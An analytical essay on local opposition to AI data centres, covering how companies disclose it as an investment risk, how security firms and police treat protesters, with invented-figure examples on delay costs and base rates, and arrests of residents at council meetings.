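US securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks of investing in them, known as risk factors. Companies publish these in the prospectus for their first share sale, usually on Form S-1, and in each annual report. They report important changes in quarterly reports. They don't have to estimate how likely each risk is or how much it would cost.

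A risk factor is a reason a forecast might turn out wrong, not a forecast itself. On its earnings call of 29 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) likewise distinguished its predictions from the risk factors that could make its results differ from them.

Lawyers also have good reason to list too many risks. Shareholders may sue over a danger that a company knew about and left out, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that never came true. 杨 points out in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* that risk factors give companies legal protection as well as informing investors. The length of a risk section is therefore a poor measure of how risky a company is. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 run to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's.

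### What companies have told investors

In its October 2025 quarterly report, Microsoft told investors that it faced "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent that may impede or delay" construction. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025) described this as a new risk to the company's plans. Microsoft stated that it already faced opposition and was uncertain only about the effect on construction.

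Microsoft (2026) repeated the sentence in its next quarterly report, in January, as part of a risk factor about outages and lost data. It was an odd place for the sentence, because objections at a zoning hearing can delay a data centre but don't cause outages. In its annual report of July 2026, Microsoft moved the subject to a new risk factor about failing to build enough infrastructure, alongside power shortages, permits and scarce labour. It also expanded the wording to include state moratoria and "increasingly coordinated opposition" across jurisdictions, involving elected officials, policymakers and advocacy groups.

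Microsoft lists delays, lost opportunities to build, extra compliance duties and higher costs as possible results, all of which are business risks. Terrorist attacks appear several pages later, in a risk factor about catastrophic events that also covers earthquakes, severe weather, cyberattacks and pandemics. The same risk factor covers armed conflict, for which Microsoft gave Ukraine as an example in January and had added the Middle East by July. Microsoft doesn't suggest in either risk factor that opponents of data centres might attack one.

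Smaller companies have begun to disclose opposition too. Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for Issuers* cites Stratcap Digital Infrastructure, which told investors that "community opposition, litigation or permitting delays" could slow or end its projects. DPC Holdings, which makes power equipment, warned that environmental permitting and limited grid capacity could reduce demand for its turbines. Intelligize, which sells software for researching securities filings, advises companies to check whether their disclosures cover these risks. If many follow that advice, more filings will mention opposition even if opposition itself stays the same.

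A filing that doesn't mention public opposition is also weak evidence that a company faces none. Gizmodo noted that SpaceX's prospectus covered the company's reliance on natural gas as a regulatory matter rather than as a source of public anger about pollution. Yet SpaceX needs a county vote for its planned campus in Arizona.

According to 杨, CNBC reported in August, before Anthropic filed for its IPO, that people familiar with the plans expected public backlash to be a key risk factor. The prospectus came out in October and did warn of "political backlash", but Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that this meant reactions to the company's position on AI safety. Political opposition to Anthropic's views on regulation has little in common with local concerns about data centres, such as their effect on wells, so the warning doesn't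 confirm CNBC's report.

The risk factors that attracted most attention were broader still, including Anthropic's statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith 2026) cites an Oxford economist who thinks the biggest threat to the company's ambitions comes from county zoning boards and town halls in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. This is an outsider's opinion, not a disclosure by Anthropic, but investors seem to have had similar concerns. 杨 reports that they repeatedly asked Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, how slower data-centre construction would affect the business.

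### Who pays for a delay

Investors care about data-centre delays because an AI company can't sell computing capacity it doesn't have. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* cites Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial-data firm PitchBook, who said that delays caused by local opposition hurt both Anthropic's growth and its profit margins.

Anthropic owns little of the infrastructure it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Other companies pay for the buildings, and they can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to rent the buildings from them.

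A delay therefore affects several companies. The developer may owe interest on land and equipment before it receives any rent, its lenders wait longer for a finished building to secure their loans, and Anthropic has fewer chips than it planned for. Each lease determines how they share the loss. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the property firm JLL's data-centre business, told reporters that opponents had organised door-to-door campaigns against seven or eight of his recent deals. "It's becoming a huge problem," he said, according to GlobeSt.

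Insurance does little to cover losses from community opposition. Developers can buy cover for a late opening, but the usual policy pays only if insured physical damage, such as a fire, caused the delay. It does not pay when a project is held up by a lost rezoning vote. Property and terrorism policies can pay for an attack, although war cover is often separate and expensive, and insurance prices in the Gulf have risen since the Iranian strikes. Owners can usually pass part of the cost of an attack to insurers, but they, their lenders and their tenants have to bear the cost of opposition.

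Banks and insurers seldom publish the terms they give individual projects, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a contested hearing adds to a project's interest rate, or whether an insurer charges more for a site that faces local opposition. To justify a higher premium, an insurer would need evidence that opposition makes damage more likely, and no such evidence exists for data centres.

### A year's delay compared with a rare attack

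Opposition can be a large business risk while adding little security risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion AI data centre in a country at peace and expects to run it for 15 years. Opponents have a 30 per cent chance of delaying it by a year, which would cost $1 billion in interest, higher building costs and lost income. Each year of operation also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would cost $2 billion in repairs and lost income.

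*expected cost = chance of the event × cost if it happens*

| Event (all figures invented) | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost over the project's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay caused by lawful opposition | 30 per cent, once | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Serious attack | 0.1 per cent a year for 15 years | $2 billion | $30 million |
| Serious attack, if opposition makes attacks half as likely again | 0.15 per cent a year for 15 years | $2 billion | $45 million |

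An attack would cost twice as much as the delay, but its expected cost is only a tenth as large. Even if opposition raised the chance of an attack by half, it would add only $15 million to the expected cost of attacks, compared with $300 million from delay. The two expected costs would be equal if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 per cent, ten times the invented figure. The chance could easily be higher than that at a site in a war zone.

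The chance of an attack is the least certain estimate in the table, because nobody has a reliable count of attacks to base it on. The estimated cost of the delay may also be too high, since equipment shortages might have held up the site anyway.

Expected cost also leaves out deaths and injuries, which are the main reason to take even a small chance of violence seriously. A company may therefore reasonably spend more on guards and fire protection than the calculation suggests. But most of that spending would be necessary even if the neighbours liked the project, because thieves, disgruntled employees and distant extremists would still pose a threat.

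### How security consultancies join protest to attack

Microsoft treated opposition and terrorism separately, but security consultancies often describe them as stages of a single progression. Control Risks, which advises companies on political and security risks, says opposition progresses from negative comments online to organised marches and, increasingly, "real world physical risks". It says activism and community sentiment are now first on the agenda when it meets data-centre developers.

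It advises developers to monitor activist narratives before they affect a project, engage communities earlier, answer misinformation with evidence, anticipate changes in protest tactics and stress-test their physical security. Each measure may be sensible on its own, but presenting them as one programme suggests that protest marches are an early stage of an attack.

Control Risks' examples don't support this. In December 2025 an Arizona city council unanimously rejected a $2 billion AI data centre after nearly 300 residents came to a meeting, and in June 2026 a Virginia project ended largely because of local lawsuits and protests. In both places the opponents won by lawful means. As evidence of a turn to violence, Control Risks cites the shooting in Indianapolis and two attacks on Sam Altman's home. Nobody knows whether the Indianapolis gunman had ever joined a campaign, and neither attack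 on Altman's home has a known link to data centres.

Control Risks recommends monitoring to identify concerns before they gain momentum and to get early warning of protest tactics, and says that several developers around the world have recently adopted it. Monitoring can help residents. For example, a developer that notices people worrying about their wells can publish a water study before the hearing. A company could also use the same tools to find out who is planning a demonstration, which many residents would find intimidating, though Control Risks doesn't suggest this.

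It also attributes some opposition to misconceptions, and its example is accurate. A data centre with closed-loop cooling uses far less water than one with an older design, and news coverage often misses the difference. But some low-water systems use more electricity, which is another of the residents' main complaints. Correcting the misconception about water may therefore shift the argument to electricity use without settling it.

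In a January 2026 article, Chris Hammond, a managing director at the security company Pinkerton, writes that threats increasingly come from "local communities concerned about environmental impact, noise, and resource consumption" rather than from sophisticated state actors. He advises operators to ask whether organised opposition at a site could escalate into vandalism or disruption. Hammond gives no example of a community that attacked a data centre, and the article predates the Indianapolis shooting and the Iranian strikes.

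*Data Center Security* (2026), by the risk-advisory firm Kroll, lists activism alongside labour tensions, public controversy and geopolitical pressure as things that can quickly affect physical security. It doesn't single out local residents, and most of its advice is about insiders, workplace violence and rehearsing for a crisis. A large demonstration at a gate can affect security even if no one intends harm, because it may block an ambulance or draw guards away from another entrance.

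All three firms sell the services that they recommend. Control Risks offers a resilience framework for data centres, Pinkerton promotes its Crime Index and Risk Pulse tools, and Kroll advertises threat management and security consulting. They can sell more of these services if clients treat a zoning dispute as a possible security threat and not only as a legal matter. This commercial interest doesn't make their advice wrong, and they may know of incidents that their clients have kept quiet.

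### How Pool Re grades terrorism

Pool Re's *Media and communications* (2026), a terrorism threat assessment, distinguishes more sharply between terrorism and protest. Pool Re, a British reinsurer backed by the government, covers other insurers' losses from terrorism. It pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, so it has a practical reason to separate the two.

Pool Re's main finding is that there is a "realistic possibility" that terrorists could have the intent to attack British data centres. On the scale it uses, which comes from British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of 40 to 54 per cent. The chance of an attack is lower, because it also depends on whether the terrorists have the ability and whether the police stop them.

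Several of Pool Re's other likelihood grades apply only if there is an attack. Pool Re thinks it highly likely that the attacker would be an individual or a small cell using simple methods, and almost certain that they would aim to damage or disrupt the site more than to hurt people. It considers left-wing, anarchist, single-issue or extreme right-wing attackers more likely than Islamists, who tend to prefer mass casualties. These judgements can help a site manager choose protective measures, but an insurer also needs to know how often attacks occur to calculate a premium.

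The record of past incidents is thin. Pool Re lists five, in Britain and the United States, as evidence that terrorists have had the intent and capability to attack data centres and related infrastructure. Only one was an actual attack, the 2013 shooting at a California substation, and the FBI found no sign of terrorism in it. Three others were the alleged Telehouse plot, Seth Pendley's plan to bomb an Amazon site, and a conspiracy to attack Maryland's power grid, for which Brandon Russell, a right-wing extremist, was sentenced to 20 years in prison. In the fifth, prosecutors in February 2025 charged Ethan Early, 25, with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre in Memphis. Pool Re describes his motive as unclear.

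Pool Re assesses non-violent direct action separately. It sees a realistic possibility that activists could intend to protest at British data centres over their environmental effects, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone would designate this as terrorism. Pool Re's own scale defines "highly unlikely" as a 10 to 24 per cent chance, which would be alarmingly high for a peaceful protest, so it probably used the phrase loosely.

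Pool Re still lists the entry under other potential threats, and the example it gives is a countryside charity that opposed a 12-building campus in 2023. Opposing a building is neither direct action nor a threat. Pool Re separates protest from terrorism much more carefully than Pinkerton does, but it hasn't fully separated lawful objection from protest. Pool Re's information stops at 26 January 2026, before the strikes in the Gulf and the shooting in Indianapolis.

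### Social licence and consent

Control Risks urges developers to treat social licence as "a core delivery risk" rather than only a matter of reputation. Social licence is an industry term for a community's acceptance of a project, as distinct from its legal permits. Mining companies popularised the term, and Control Risks thinks data-centre developers can learn from how mining and oil companies responded to similar opposition.

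This language can be criticised for treating consent as an obstacle to manage. The other side can refuse to grant a licence, but none of the five steps Control Risks recommends is to change the plan, move the site or abandon the project. Microsoft likewise lists the involvement of elected officials as a cause of delay, although deciding how to use local land is part of their job and residents see refusal as a legitimate outcome of a hearing.

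Securities law also requires Microsoft to tell its shareholders what a moratorium might cost them, but not to tell a town how a data centre might affect its water supply. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to investors and little about dangers to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. This could be useful at a planning hearing if it covered individual sites, though companies could also bury important facts in another long document.

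Companies can answer that they disclose opposition because the law requires them to report material risks, not because they are judging residents. A shareholder who lost money on a cancelled campus could justly complain if the company had not disclosed the opposition. Companies can also argue that treating opposition as a serious risk gives managers a reason to listen to residents, whereas an executive who thinks a hearing is a formality may not bother to reduce generator noise.

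This defends the filings well, but it is less convincing as a defence of how developers often behave. According to Uptime Institute's *Microsoft’s Community-First Plan needs more work* (2026), developers typically negotiate sites and utility agreements under non-disclosure terms and announce a project only when the decisions are effectively final. Consultation at that point can improve details such as landscaping, but it probably can't change the location. The Uptime Institute says this practice has increasingly provoked resistance, so the secrecy may be creating some of the business risk.

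Security arguments can also displace residents' complaints. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, has sued over pollution from gas turbines that power an xAI facility near Memphis. Intelligize reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that the facility is critical to the Department of War and that the US military used xAI's Grok model in operations against Iran. Even if true, these claims don't show whether the turbines are polluting the air, and they could help an enemy argue that the site is a military objective.

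### Outreach, binding agreements and the right to refuse

Companies respond to opposition most readily with outreach. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promises to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of its electricity, including new grid equipment, so that households don't pay for it. This addresses one of the most common complaints about data centres. In a May handout, Microsoft (2026) also lists what communities have already gained. It paid $26.4 million in property taxes in central Washington in 2024, 14.8 per cent of all property taxes in two counties, and its data centres employ about 1,180 people in three Virginia counties.

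The tax payments are substantial, but the company that wants the permits chose which benefits to list in the handout. Rose Weinschenk of the Uptime Institute points out in *Project approval will hinge on local benefit guarantees* (2026) that the January plan isn't a legal contract, and that Microsoft may not have the authority to decide how a utility divides the cost of grid upgrades. If regulators refuse Microsoft's request, residents have no way to enforce the promise.

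Weinschenk recommends community benefits agreements, contracts that commit a developer to specific results. For example, a developer might accept a limit on water use and pay a penalty for exceeding it. In Tucson, Arizona, a company promised a "water-positive" project, one that would return more water than it used, but offered neither a limit nor an enforceable guarantee. The city council stopped the project and passed an ordinance requiring large water users to disclose their consumption to the city.

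An agreement's value depends on its terms and on who negotiates it. A small group may sign on behalf of a divided town, and developers often want the signatories to promise in return not to oppose the project. Enforcing the contract against a very rich company may also cost more than the town can afford. General rules avoid some of these problems because they apply to every developer. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order in August setting strict standards for data centres, according to 杨. Courts can also impose conditions. Intelligize describes a California case in which the city of Pittsburg must require a data centre to use renewable power and recycled cooling water.

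Some opponents want to block data centres rather than win better terms. More than 230 advocacy groups signed a letter in January 2026 asking Congress for a complete moratorium, and Weinschenk thinks the national movement has little interest in negotiating. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew a data centre after officials indicated that the council would reject it unanimously. GlobeSt reports that the project would have brought in about half the city's budget. Since the council was expected to reject the project despite that revenue, a better benefits agreement might have failed too.

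The right to refuse a data centre matters even to residents who would accept one on good terms, because a developer that can build regardless has little reason to sign a costly contract. The main argument against this right is that each town may refuse a project that would benefit the whole region, and developers may then go to poorer places less able to resist. State rules on water, noise and electricity costs could protect those places without removing anyone's vote.

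The right to refuse is the most expensive of these remedies for a developer, and asking the state legislature to override local zoning may look cheaper. But if Yannick Veilleux-Lepage is right that closing off channels for opposition makes violence more likely, an override would reduce the company's business risk while raising its security risk. A company that put both risks on a single list could easily miss this, because it would expect anything that weakened the opposition to make its sites safer.

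## Police and intelligence files on opponents, and the criticism of them

In December 2025, police analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center (DVIC) in Philadelphia wrote a warning about AI data centres that listed vandalism alongside complaints about electricity bills. DVIC is one of about 80 fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal police in the US share intelligence. States and cities run them, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides money, staff and access to federal intelligence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that fusion centers began as counter-terrorism hubs but quickly expanded to cover any crime or hazard. It also says that DHS has failed to make sure they use its support properly.

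### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* made the warning public in June 2026. By then the DVIC had sent it to other police agencies across the country, marked "for official use only". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media*, the warning appears to date from 4 December 2025, names no author, and devotes about three of its 13 pages to data centres. The Inquirer's reporters could not independently verify the document, although a later opinion column in the same newspaper, *You hate data centers* (2026), claimed that the Inquirer had confirmed it. The document is probably genuine, because a police spokesman responded to questions about it and neither news article mentions a denial.

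The analysts mainly concluded that domestic violent extremists (DVEs) were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres around Philadelphia. US agencies use the term DVE for people who pursue political or social ends through unlawful violence without foreign direction. The conclusion would be true if a single extremist had briefly considered the idea. The analysts had "medium confidence" that the region's data centres might face physical or cyber threats, and they acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" them. They still predicted that extremists would probably increase their efforts to disable data centres, and would later hack them for information or money.

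They based this on news articles, one journal article and DHS reports on publicly available online material. Some of the posts they cited were weak evidence. One unnamed user wanted to "burn down" data centres. An unsigned post on a local anti-capitalist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the human revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. It urged readers to attack but named no target, and its illustration was a cartoon of an old computer stuck with arrows. A meme on a local Facebook account was about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure", but The Intercept found other copies of it unconnected to any particular site.

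Two items were more serious, and police had good reason to look into both. The analysts wrote that people commenting on the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". The Inquirer also reports that some users talked about visiting data centres with explosives.

The most heavily criticised passage lists signs that the threat might be growing in the short term. These include small acts of vandalism, "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Only the vandalism is clearly a crime. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so the analysts were treating what they themselves described as protected activity as a sign of danger. The region had roughly 16 data centres and three more planned, and the analysts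 warned that the new ones could provoke "significant pushback".

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for the Philadelphia police, replied that the DVIC respects the right to peaceful advocacy. He said its assessments are meant to give police "situational awareness" and do not portray lawful speech as criminal. He declined to discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring was continuing. His reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the analysts had called complaints about bills a sign that crime was becoming more likely, not a crime in themselves.

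### Files on "anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026, the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished files from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers. According to Gizmodo's summary of the findings, *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, agencies were producing a growing number of reports that seemed to connect hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. Some used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which does not appear in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism. The page count is a poor measure of how much attention the subject received, since a bulletin can cover many topics. Most of the 13 pages in the Philadelphia document, for example, were about other subjects.

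In one file, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, which might fuel large protests that turn into unrest and extremist violence. This forecast would be very hard to disprove. The bureau also highlighted the case of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group known for extreme beliefs about AI and linked to several killings. Several fusion centers were tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Tom's Hardware criticised the New York report for apparently grouping different ideologies, ordinary concerns and online trolling into one broad category.

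The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence, and criminal activity that is a federal crime or threatens national security. This describes the FBI's own investigations but does not explain why fusion centers were following budget meetings. DHS and the New York bureau did not immediately reply to Gizmodo.

Gizmodo connects the files with National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump issued on 25 September 2025. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), directs Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which the FBI works with other agencies, to investigate political violence and the people who organise or fund it. It names anti-capitalism, anti-Americanism and anti-Christianity among the "common threads" behind such violence. It also orders the attorney general to issue guidance on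 recurring motives and other warning signs, and calls for grants to help police detect domestic terrorism.

NSPM-7 does not mention AI or data centres, but it could affect disputes about them. Its investigations are supposed to concern crimes, and officials must follow existing law, so it does not authorise them to investigate somebody for complaining about an electricity bill. But the blog post in the Philadelphia bulletin combined anti-capitalism with a call to attack, and the memorandum includes trespass among its examples of politically motivated terrorist acts. An official who read that example broadly could apply it to a protester who refused to leave a building site.

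Civil-liberties groups expect NSPM-7 to be interpreted broadly. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum in effect adds nonprofits and activists to Trump's list of internal enemies. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, writes that a presidential order has turned the system of police cooperation built after the 11 September attacks against the administration's political opponents.

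The Philadelphia bulletin came ten weeks after NSPM-7, but neither news account mentions the analysts citing it. Fusion centers had issued similar warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines long before the memorandum. The Intercept (2026) later found fusion-center documents on the antifa movement that borrowed the tone and some of the language of Trump's attacks on the left. Brendan McQuade, who studies fusion centers at the University of Southern Maine, told The Intercept that "the incentive structure is clear", because Trump wants security agencies to act against his perceived enemies. The memorandum therefore probably encouraged an existing practice.

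Since the files became public, federal politicians and officials have pushed for more scrutiny of opponents. In June, Republicans in Congress asked the FBI to investigate whether China was influencing the opposition (Collins, 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). In September, the Justice Department warned of "criminal liability" for people who further a foreign power's propaganda or other goals without notifying the government, even at public demonstrations. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, interprets the warning as aimed at opponents of AI, because two days earlier Trump had begun blaming China for the opposition. This is an inference from the timing, as the warning did not name any particular protests. Foreign-agent laws apply to people who act on behalf of a foreign government or organisation,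 so a resident who simply wants the same outcome as China does not have to register.

### What critics object to

Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that he expected more police scrutiny of people with legitimate concerns about AI data centres and hoped it would not chill debate. Scrutiny chills debate when people who have done nothing wrong keep quiet for fear of attracting official attention. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the comments people decide not to make.

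Karen Feridun, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, told the Inquirer columnist Will Bunch that activists regard the monitoring as intimidation. She also said, "The more they try to silence us, the louder we'll get." Feridun said police had spied on her earlier campaign against fracking. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland-security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists. Her defiance is poor evidence that monitoring deters no one, because a veteran organiser is much less likely to be put off than someone thinking of attending a first hearing.

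A second objection is that the categories are too vague. The Philadelphia analysts discussed white supremacists, anarchists and what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists" in one short assessment. These groups have different aims and probably different ways of acting, though they may all dislike data centres. "Anti-tech violent extremism" is vaguer still if analysts use it for both LaSota's group and angry residents. Killings linked to LaSota's group could then make the residents seem dangerous too.

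Hetznecker also criticised the quality of the evidence, saying that analysts who mentioned nuclear material were trying to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". Sharing bulletins nationally could exaggerate the threat further. If an office in another state cites the Philadelphia bulletin and a third office cites both, a reader may think three agencies found the threat independently when all of them relied on the same few posts.

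The remaining objection is that police are serving the interests of technology companies. Hetznecker called the monitoring an old strategy for dealing with people who challenge corporate interests. On the right, The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026) accuses technology companies of helping to create a pretext for criminalising speech, and says police should concentrate on real threats, such as jihadists and left-wing violence. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. The groups also want data centres designated as critical infrastructure.

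None of these accounts shows that a company asked for the Philadelphia bulletin. Companies have a legitimate need for warnings about arson, which would endanger workers as well as property. But the files can help a developer that never asked for them, because people may take residents less seriously at a hearing once police have associated their complaints with extremism. Fusion centers include selected private-sector representatives, so companies may also learn of such warnings while the residents concerned know nothing about them.

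### The "Cop City" precedent

Something similar happened in Atlanta, where protesters opposed a large police training centre they called "Cop City". In a December 2023 letter to Congress, the Brennan Center (2023) and other groups complained that DHS had described opponents of the project as domestic violent extremists (DVEs) for more than a year. In one report, the department's intelligence office treated criticism of environmental damage and "anti-law enforcement sentiment" as DVE narratives. It also listed acts of vandalism around the country as domestic violent extremism, although the Brennan Center says they were apparently unrelated.

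Georgia authorities killed a protester in disputed circumstances a few weeks after that report. The Brennan Center argues that DHS's work fuelled the state's wider crackdown and that such language encourages harsher policing and prosecution, but it does not say that the report led to the killing. Its argument is plausible, though DHS's influence is hard to separate from the state's own reasons for acting. Some opponents also committed serious crimes, including setting fire to construction equipment at the site in March 2023.

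In both Atlanta and Philadelphia, analysts treated a common complaint about a building project as a sign of extremism. The Philadelphia analysts had less reason to do so, because they knew of no specific plans to attack a data centre in the region they covered. The groups behind the letter asked Congress to investigate DHS and pass laws to prevent further abuses. Two years later, the Philadelphia analysts listed DHS reports among their sources.

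### Why police look ahead

Police can reply that attacks on data centres and on people connected with AI are real. Arsonists struck the Equinix site near Paris a few weeks before the Philadelphia bulletin, and the Indianapolis shooting came four months after it. The alleged White House plot followed in June 2026, and the Miami Herald (2026) reports that data centres were among the grievances behind it. An intelligence office that waited for a detailed plan would often be too late. The posts were public, and the analysts acknowledged that they knew little about specific plans.

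This is a good defence of looking for threats and of investigating people who discuss explosives or possible targets, but a much weaker one of the list of indicators. If the analysts had left out protests, boycotts and utility bills, the bulletin would still have contained every item that suggested a possible crime. Police need to know when a large crowd is coming so they can manage traffic and keep people safe, but they can plan for a demonstration without recording it as a sign of extremism.

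Later attacks did little to vindicate the bulletin either. None of the eleven cases described earlier took place in the Philadelphia area. The Indianapolis gunman attacked an official's home, whereas the bulletin was about threats to data centres. Tips from the public, not monitoring of this kind, exposed both Seth Pendley's bomb plot and the White House plot.

A bulletin doesn't order officers to do anything, but they can act on its warning very quickly. According to records obtained by The Intercept (2025), Ohio's main fusion center told Ohio State University's police about a planned student protest over Gaza. Within two hours, the campus police chief had told officers that arrest and removal was the "preferred course of action" for offences such as trespass. Police cleared the protesters' encampment that night and arrested 36 people. They might have done so without the warning, but it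 gave them time to prepare.

### Why a common indicator mostly flags harmless people

Even if every future attacker complained about data centres first, a person who complains could still be unlikely to become an attacker. That likelihood depends on the base rate, the share of the whole population planning an attack.

Suppose a region has a million critics of data centres, ten of whom are plotting an attack. These numbers are invented, and ten is deliberately high. Police consider two indicators. The first is complaining online about data centres, which nine of the plotters and 10 per cent of the peaceful critics do. The second is asking online how to attack a named site. Five of the plotters do this, and so does one in 100,000 of the peaceful critics, as a joke or to show off.

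*chance that a flagged person is a plotter = plotters flagged ÷ everyone flagged*

| All figures invented | Complains online | Asks how to attack a named site |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters flagged | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Peaceful critics flagged | 99,999 of 999,990 | 10 of 999,990 |
| Everyone flagged | 100,008 | 15 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | About 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3 |

The first indicator finds nearly all the plotters but is useless in practice, because checking everyone it flags would take one officer about 50 years at an hour per person. The second indicator misses half the plotters, but one officer could check all 15 people it flags in two days. Combining the two would not help much, because almost everyone who asks how to attack a data centre has probably also complained about one.

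Common indicators work badly for assessing the threat to a region, as well as for choosing individuals to investigate. The Philadelphia analysts' list can fairly be read as an assessment of regional threat only. Suppose that one of 100 regions will have an attack next year, and that 80 regions, including that one, have protests and complaints about bills. Police who don't know which regions those are would put the chance of an attack in any one region at 1 in 100. Knowing that a region has protests and complaints raises the chance only to 1 in 80.

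The real indicator may be even more common than this. Seven in ten Americans oppose a local data centre, according to Gallup, and about a fifth of opponents mention costs such as utility bills. Criticism of bills is likely to rise when bills rise, whether or not anyone is planning violence. The narrower signs that the Counter Extremism Project suggests, such as reconnaissance of a specific target, are much rarer and so far more useful.

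### Arrests at public meetings

Police have arrested some residents who opposed data centres, usually for breaking the rules of a meeting. The news site Futurism counted at least 37 arrests in early 2026, and 12 other confrontations in which someone called the police, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). Most of those arrested had been peaceful and had broken what Tom's Hardware calls "petty rules". The count probably misses some arrests that got no news coverage. Gliha and Freeman report arrests at public meetings alongside threats against officials, but these are separate problems unless the same people are responsible for both.

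In February, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested Darren Blanchard, a farmer who had spoken for slightly longer than the three minutes allowed at a city council meeting. The city charged him with criminal trespass, which carries a $200 penalty, and he said he would fight the charge, according to 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long*. The police said officers do not enforce the council's rules unless a city official orders them to, and that Blanchard had refused to leave, according to AI-Radar's *Arrest During City Council Meeting*.

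The arrest of Lux Claridge, a physics teacher in Emporia, Kansas, attracted more attention. Claridge went to a city meeting on 22 July to oppose a hyperscale data centre planned for 1,000 acres of prairie. Carroll (2026), in *Teacher Arrested for Clapping at Data Centre Meeting in US*, reports that the mayor, Becky Smith, had told the audience not to clap, snap their fingers or make rude comments. Claridge applauded a critic of the project anyway, insisted on the right to do so and told officers to "drag me out", which they did. The official account is that Claridge had not complied with the officers' efforts to remove Claridge.

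Police held Claridge for eight hours, and the city brought charges of disorderly conduct and interfering with a law enforcement officer. The city dropped the case in August and passed the information to the county, according to Gault (2026), *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*. Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher who clapped during public hearings* quotes the city as saying the case was "dismissed without prejudice", which means prosecutors could bring it again.

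Some confrontations are harder to judge. A Los Angeles Times story carried by ArcaMax reports that at a county board meeting in Imperial County, California, a resident held up a sheet of paper, told the chair, Peggy Price, that opponents had the signatures to recall her, and then said, "Count your days." The meeting led to an arrest, which another resident called an attempt to suppress their voices. Following a mention of recall signatures, the remark most naturally means that Price would soon lose her office, but an analyst who found those three words in a keyword search could easily record them as a death threat. KSL's *Residents cited after physical altercation over data center discussion* reports that a meeting in Utah County ended in a physical altercation between protesters and law enforcement, and that residents received citations.

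Local governments can limit speaking time and remove people who disrupt a meeting if they apply the same rules to supporters and opponents. Officials need some power to do this because one person who refuses to stop talking can keep others from being heard. But arrest is a severe response to a few extra seconds of speech or a round of applause, and it can convince residents that officials have already taken sides. Police in Indiana arrested Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, after he refused to identify himself on the record, and he called his removal "a flex of power".

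The accounts of these arrests do not link them to fusion-center warnings. Most of the arrests seem to have started when an official enforced a local rule, and the known penalties are small. The charges could matter more if prosecutors applied the felony trespass laws that some states have for critical infrastructure, or if federal investigators interpreted NSPM-7's reference to trespass broadly.

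Emporia's response affected many people besides Claridge. After the arrest, the city commission moved its meetings online and ended public comment "in the interest of public safety". It planned to allow comments again on 2 September, six weeks after the arrest. Claridge quoted the mayor as saying she was willing to give residents "another shot to act like grown ups".
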